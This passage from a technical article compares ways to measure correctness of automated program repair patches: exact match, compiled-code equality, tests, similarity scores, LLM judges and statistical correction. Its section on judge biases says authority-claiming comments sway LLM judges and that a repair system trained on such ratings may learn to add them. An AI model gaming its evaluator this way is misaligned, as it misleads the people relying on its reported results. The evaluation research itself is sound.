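| Kind of patch | Bugs, summed over 11 tools | Relative to genuine fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens as the reference fix | 254 | 80% |
| Same compiled code | 297 | 93% |
| Genuine | 319 | 100% |
| Passes the tests | 510 | 160% |

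Comparing compiled code instead of tokens closes about two-thirds of the gap between the lower bound and the number of genuine fixes. It requires no tests or human readers.

These results probably overstate how well compiled-code equality identifies correct fixes. Single-line bugs leave little room for alternative fixes, and "genuine" here excludes correct fixes that behave differently from the developer's. The tools also had many attempts at each bug. AlphaRepair, the only one based on a large language model, had a compiler-equivalent patch for 48 of the 50 bugs it fixed, but only 72 of its 152 genuine patches were compiler-equivalent. With one attempt per bug, compiled-code equality would have missed many more of its correct fixes.

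### Correlation with genuine fixes

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how closely each metric tracks genuine fixes across the tools. Their published counts give these Pearson coefficients, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship:

| Metric | By share of bugs | By share of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Same compiled code | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Passes the tests | 0.99 | 0.92 |

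PraPR has a large effect on the second row. It produced genuine fixes for 37 bugs but compiler-equivalent fixes for only 20. Without PraPR, the coefficient for compiled code, measured by share of bugs, rises from 0.95 to above 0.99.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that compiled-code equality is the most efficient substitute for reading patches. That is reasonable for a rough comparison of many tools. But the tools fixed between 6 and 50 bugs each, and almost any sensible metric can distinguish a tool that fixes 6 bugs from one that fixes 50. Tools of similar quality are harder to rank. Recoder, SelfAPR and TBar each genuinely fixed 40 bugs, yet the token match gives counts of 19, 33 and 34, and the tests give 56, 67 and 65.

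A tighter lower bound can also expose errors in testing. Ouyang and colleagues inserted 1,700 artificial bugs into working programs and used the original programs as the reference fixes. The repair tool SelfAPR produced a compiler-equivalent patch for 1,157 of these bugs but a passing patch for only 1,020. For at least 137 bugs, therefore, it restored the original program but the patch failed the test run. Flaky tests or a fault in the software that ran them could explain this. Two other tools also had compiler-equivalent patches for more bugs than they had passing patches, though the differences were smaller.

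### Why similarity scores give no bound

Similarity scores look like the obvious next step, since they give partial credit to a patch that nearly matches. CodeBLEU is the best known of them for code. According to *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), it is a weighted sum of four comparisons with the reference:

- the short sequences of tokens that the two versions share
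- the same, with more weight on the programming language's keywords
- the parts of the syntax tree that they share
- how values flow between variables

None of these tells an evaluator whether the patch works. Suppose that a model leaves one letter out of the reference fix for the file server:

```
fileNme = path.basename(fileName);
dest = path.join("www", fileName);
fs.createWriteStream(dest);
```

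This patch runs without an error unless the file uses JavaScript's strict mode. It stores the clean name in a new variable that nothing reads, so the server still uses the dangerous name. The vulnerability remains even though the patch's text is almost identical to the reference fix. Patch (c) removes the vulnerability but shares much less text with the reference.

Exact match gives a lower bound on the number of correct fixes because a patch that matches the reference is correct, and test passes give an upper bound because a correct patch passes. A similarity score gives neither bound, since a patch that scores 0.9 can be wrong and a correct patch can score lower. An average similarity of 0.76 over a test set therefore doesn't mean that 76% of the patches are correct.

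CodeBLEU scores can even fall as a model improves. On Defects4J, Cai and Jiang compared two ways of training the smaller version of CodeT5+. The better one raised exact match from 5.2% to 14.1% but lowered CodeBLEU from 76.2 to 75.4, slightly below the 75.9 scored by returning the faulty code unchanged.

An evaluator could instead accept every patch whose text similarity to the reference patch is above a chosen threshold. Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested this approach in *Agentic Code Reasoning* on 100 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and 100 that had failed. They used the threshold that worked best on those same patches, which favored the approach. Text similarity agreed with the tests 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

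### Stricter tests and the missing right answers

Running a project's full test suite catches more wrong patches, but it also makes correct patches more likely to fail because of flaky tests. If each test fails by chance once in a thousand runs, over 99% of correct patches will fail a suite of 5,000 tests. An evaluator therefore has to find and remove the flaky tests first.

Developers' tests cover only what the developers thought of, so researchers also generate new ones. A program can easily produce new inputs, but it usually can't determine the correct outputs, which testers call the oracle problem.

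Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, found a partial way round it that doesn't need a reference fix. It relies on two assumptions. A correct patch should change little about how the program runs on a test that already passed, and a lot about how it runs on a test that failed. And a new input that makes the faulty program run much as it does on a passing test is probably handled correctly already. The method has three steps:

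1. Generate new inputs that reach the patched code.
2. Run them on the faulty program, record which statements run and in what order, and label each input "passing" or "failing" according to the existing tests it most resembles.
3. Run everything again on the patched program, and reject the patch if the "passing" inputs now behave very differently or the "failing" ones hardly change.

Patch (d) for the file server would probably fail step 3, because it removes the line that writes the file, which uploading `cat.png` used to reach. The test for `cat.png` would not need to check that the file exists.

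On 139 patches from older repair tools, the method rejected 56.3% of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones. On a larger sample it would probably reject some correct patches, since a good fix that reorganises a function also changes which statements run. Still, it lowers the upper bound without using the developer's fix, so a repair product could run it on new bugs.

### When tests come from the reference fix

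An evaluator who has the reference fix can work around the oracle problem by treating that fix's output as the correct output. PatchDiff and the differential test in AutoPatchBench both compare patches with the reference in this way. This catches many wrong patches, but like exact match, it can also reject acceptable patches because they differ from the reference. For example, a test generated from the reference fix for the file server would upload `photos/cat.png` and expect to find it at `www/cat.png`. Patch (c) keeps the subfolder, so it would fail this test even if the developers would have preferred to keep the subfolder.

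With enough tests that take their expected outputs from the reference fix, the pass rate stops being an upper bound on the rate of correct fixes. If these tests covered every possible input, only patches that behave identically to the reference fix would pass. Assuming the reference fix is correct, the pass rate would then be a lower bound, because it would exclude every correct fix that behaves differently. The pass rate must therefore cross the true rate at some point as tests are added, but the evaluator can't tell when from the pass rate alone.

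People can read the generated tests and remove requirements specific to the reference fix, as SWE-ABS did, to limit how often the tests reject other correct fixes.

### Language models as judges of patches

Reading every patch takes a lot of work, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. They give it the issue, the patch and sometimes the reference fix, and it classifies the patch as valid or invalid. It can accept invalid patches and reject valid ones, so the share it accepts is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share that are valid.

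Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested such a judge at Google. They collected 115 patches for 48 bugs, and every patch made the failing test pass. Three engineers labelled each patch and discussed any disagreements. They judged 44 patches valid and 71 invalid.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main setup, it used a rubric for each bug that stated the cause and listed what a valid fix must do. A model drafted the rubric from the bug report and the reference fix, and two people then edited it. Shi and colleagues also tried the unedited drafts, and the reference fix without a rubric. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts:

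| What the judge used | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Share judged valid | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric edited by people | 3 | 22 | 55% | 0.57 |
| Unedited rubric | 15 | 19 | 42% | 0.38 |
| Reference fix only | 7 | 29 | 57% | 0.39 |

The true share of correct patches was 38%. Every version of the judge accepted more patches than the engineers did, but all were much closer to the engineers' rate than the test, which had passed every patch.

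The unedited rubrics rejected a third of the valid patches. Many rubrics demanded things that a correct fix didn't need, and people had to loosen ten of the 50 because those ten accepted only fixes that resembled the developer's. The unedited rubrics still came closest to the true share of valid patches, because they wrongly accepted nearly as many patches as they wrongly rejected. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would have picked a judge that was worse at telling good patches from bad.

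On the 81 patches where all three engineers had agreed from the start, the judge with edited rubrics reached a kappa of 0.75. Of the 22 invalid patches it accepted, the engineers had initially disagreed about 14. Some of its errors therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a valid patch.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a test set for a judge at Meta. Engineers rated 57 of the patches acceptable and 187 unacceptable. A judge that rejected every patch would match their ratings 77% of the time, so kappa is a better measure here than raw agreement.

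### Judging equivalence without running code

Ugare and Chandra gave their judge a narrower question, whether a patch and the reference fix would get the same test results. The judge could explore the project and read the tests but not run them. One pair of patches shows why this is hard. Django formats years with two digits and got years before 1000 wrong, and two agents proposed these fixes:

```
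return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

With Python's built-in `format`, both patches return `76` for the year 476. But the Django file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number. A judge that reads only the two patches will probably call them equivalent.

To prevent such mistakes, Ugare and Chandra made the judge fill in a form stating what each patch changes, tracing every test through the code, and giving a counterexample if the results differ. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 89% but took almost three times as many steps. The judge still called 17% of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent, while it got only 7% of the equivalent pairs wrong.

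On the 200 patches from SWE-bench Verified, the same judge correctly predicted the test result 93% of the time. A judge that always predicted the test result would accept every incorrect patch that the tests accept. The 93% is therefore a reason to use the judge as a cheaper replacement for the tests, but it doesn't show that the judge would bring the pass rate closer to the share of patches that are actually correct.

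### Known biases of judges

A judge can also be swayed by features that don't affect whether the code works. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names, claims of authority and comments praising the code all made models more likely to accept wrong programs. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Adding the comment "approved by the security team" to patch (d) would lead some judges to rate it higher. A repair system trained on such a judge's ratings may well learn to write these comments.

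The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its accuracy. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code, and added hints to the prompt without changing the code. Accuracy rose when the hint favoured the right answer and fell when it favoured the wrong one. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came from irrelevant text, which lowered its accuracy at comparing generated tests from 77% to 63%. Some effects were large enough to change which model ranked higher.

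The errors LLM judges make depend partly on who wrote the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that all the judges it tested underrated human-written code. When they accepted wrong code, the most common reason was that they missed the bug (37% of cases).

Newer models may not make better judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of code summaries, commit messages and readability. It compared each judge with a single human rater, using the rest of the human panel as the reference. The best judges from earlier studies fell below that human standard overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent gain. Judges of patches may improve faster, because whether a patch works is less a matter of taste than readability. Comparing them with a human rater is still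 a good idea, since human labels are far from perfectly reliable.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

The pass rate depends on the true rate of correct fixes (q), the chance that a wrong patch passes (a) and the chance that a correct patch fails (b). An evaluator who knows a and b can therefore work back from the pass rate to q:

```
q = (pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)
```

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and it works equally well for a test suite or an analyser.

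In the earlier example of 200 patches, 120 passed. The check accepted 24 of the 98 wrong patches and refused 6 of the 102 correct ones, so a is 24.5% and b is 5.9%:

```
q = (0.600 − 0.245) / (1 − 0.245 − 0.059) = 0.51
```

This recovers the true rate of 51%, as it must, because a and b come from the same patches. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate them, and the result depends heavily on a. With b fixed at 5.9%, the same pass rate of 60% gives:

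| Chance that a wrong patch passes (a) | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 24.5% | 51% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 23% |

Near the right value, each extra point of *a* lowers the estimate by 0.7 points, and each extra point of *b* raises it by about as much.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if the check is poor at separating right from wrong. The correction divides by 1 − a − b, which is about 0.70 in this example but only 0.39 for Google's judge with unedited rubrics, so a one-point error in that judge's acceptance rate would become a 2.6-point error in the estimate.

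### How many patches to read

To estimate a and b, someone has to label some patches. If they label m₀ wrong patches and m₁ correct ones, and the test set has n patches with pass rate p, then Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate as

```
[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + q² · b(1 − b)/m₁ ] / (1 − a − b)²
```

With 50 labelled patches of each kind, the 51% estimate in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the true value could be anywhere from 37% to 65%.

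A person who can read 100 patches has better ways to spend the time. They could pick 100 of the system's patches at random and report the share that is correct, without using the check at all. Or they could read 50 random patches that passed and 50 that failed, and weight the results by the pass rate. In the example, 80% of the passing patches and 7.5% of the failing ones are correct:

```
0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.075 = 0.51
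```

| Use of 100 labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Label 50 wrong and 50 correct patches, then apply the formula | ± 14 points |
| Read 100 patches at random and ignore the check | ± 10 points |
| Read 50 passing and 50 failing patches | ± 9 points |

Reading some failing patches also helps estimate how many correct fixes the tests rejected, which most published counts leave out. If 50 random failing patches contain no correct fix, the share of correct fixes among all failing patches is probably below 6%.

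The formula is more useful when an evaluator wants to apply existing labels to a new system. The 80% in the calculation above applies only to one system, and a better system would have a higher share of correct patches among those that pass. The error rates a and b depend partly on the check, so they may carry over to the new system. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this is an assumption, and it can fail badly. With Datacurve's error rates for SWE-bench Pro and the best score reported on that benchmark, the formula gives an impossible true rate of 106%.

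### What to report

Reporting a second measure alongside the pass rate is already common practice. Silva and Monperrus publish a pass rate and a syntax-tree match rate for every model. *BRIEF* reports passing and correct fixes separately, and its best configuration produced 407 passing fixes and 327 correct ones for 835 bugs. Fewer evaluations report how often their check rejects a correct fix or define what counts as correct.

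The definition of a correct patch can greatly change the result. When Shi and colleagues ran their judge on 504 patches that had passed the tests, it rejected 219, 61% of them for breaking a requirement in the rubric, which could concern coding style or memory management. Some of these patches may still have fixed the bug. Whether to count them as failures depends on whether a team wants code its maintainers would merge or only needs the crash to stop.

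The evidence supports reporting both rates, a labelled random sample with the errors it revealed, and the standard that the readers applied. For the system with 200 patches, this could be as short as:

```
Passed the check:          120 of 200 (60%)
Matched the reference fix:  30 of 200 (15%)
Random sample, passing:     10 of 50 were wrong
Random sample, failing:      4 of 50 were correct
Estimated correct fixes:    51% (95% interval 42% to 60%)
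Standard: the patch does what the issue asks and breaks nothing
  else; style ignored. Two readers per patch, who had the
  reference fix but could accept other solutions.
```
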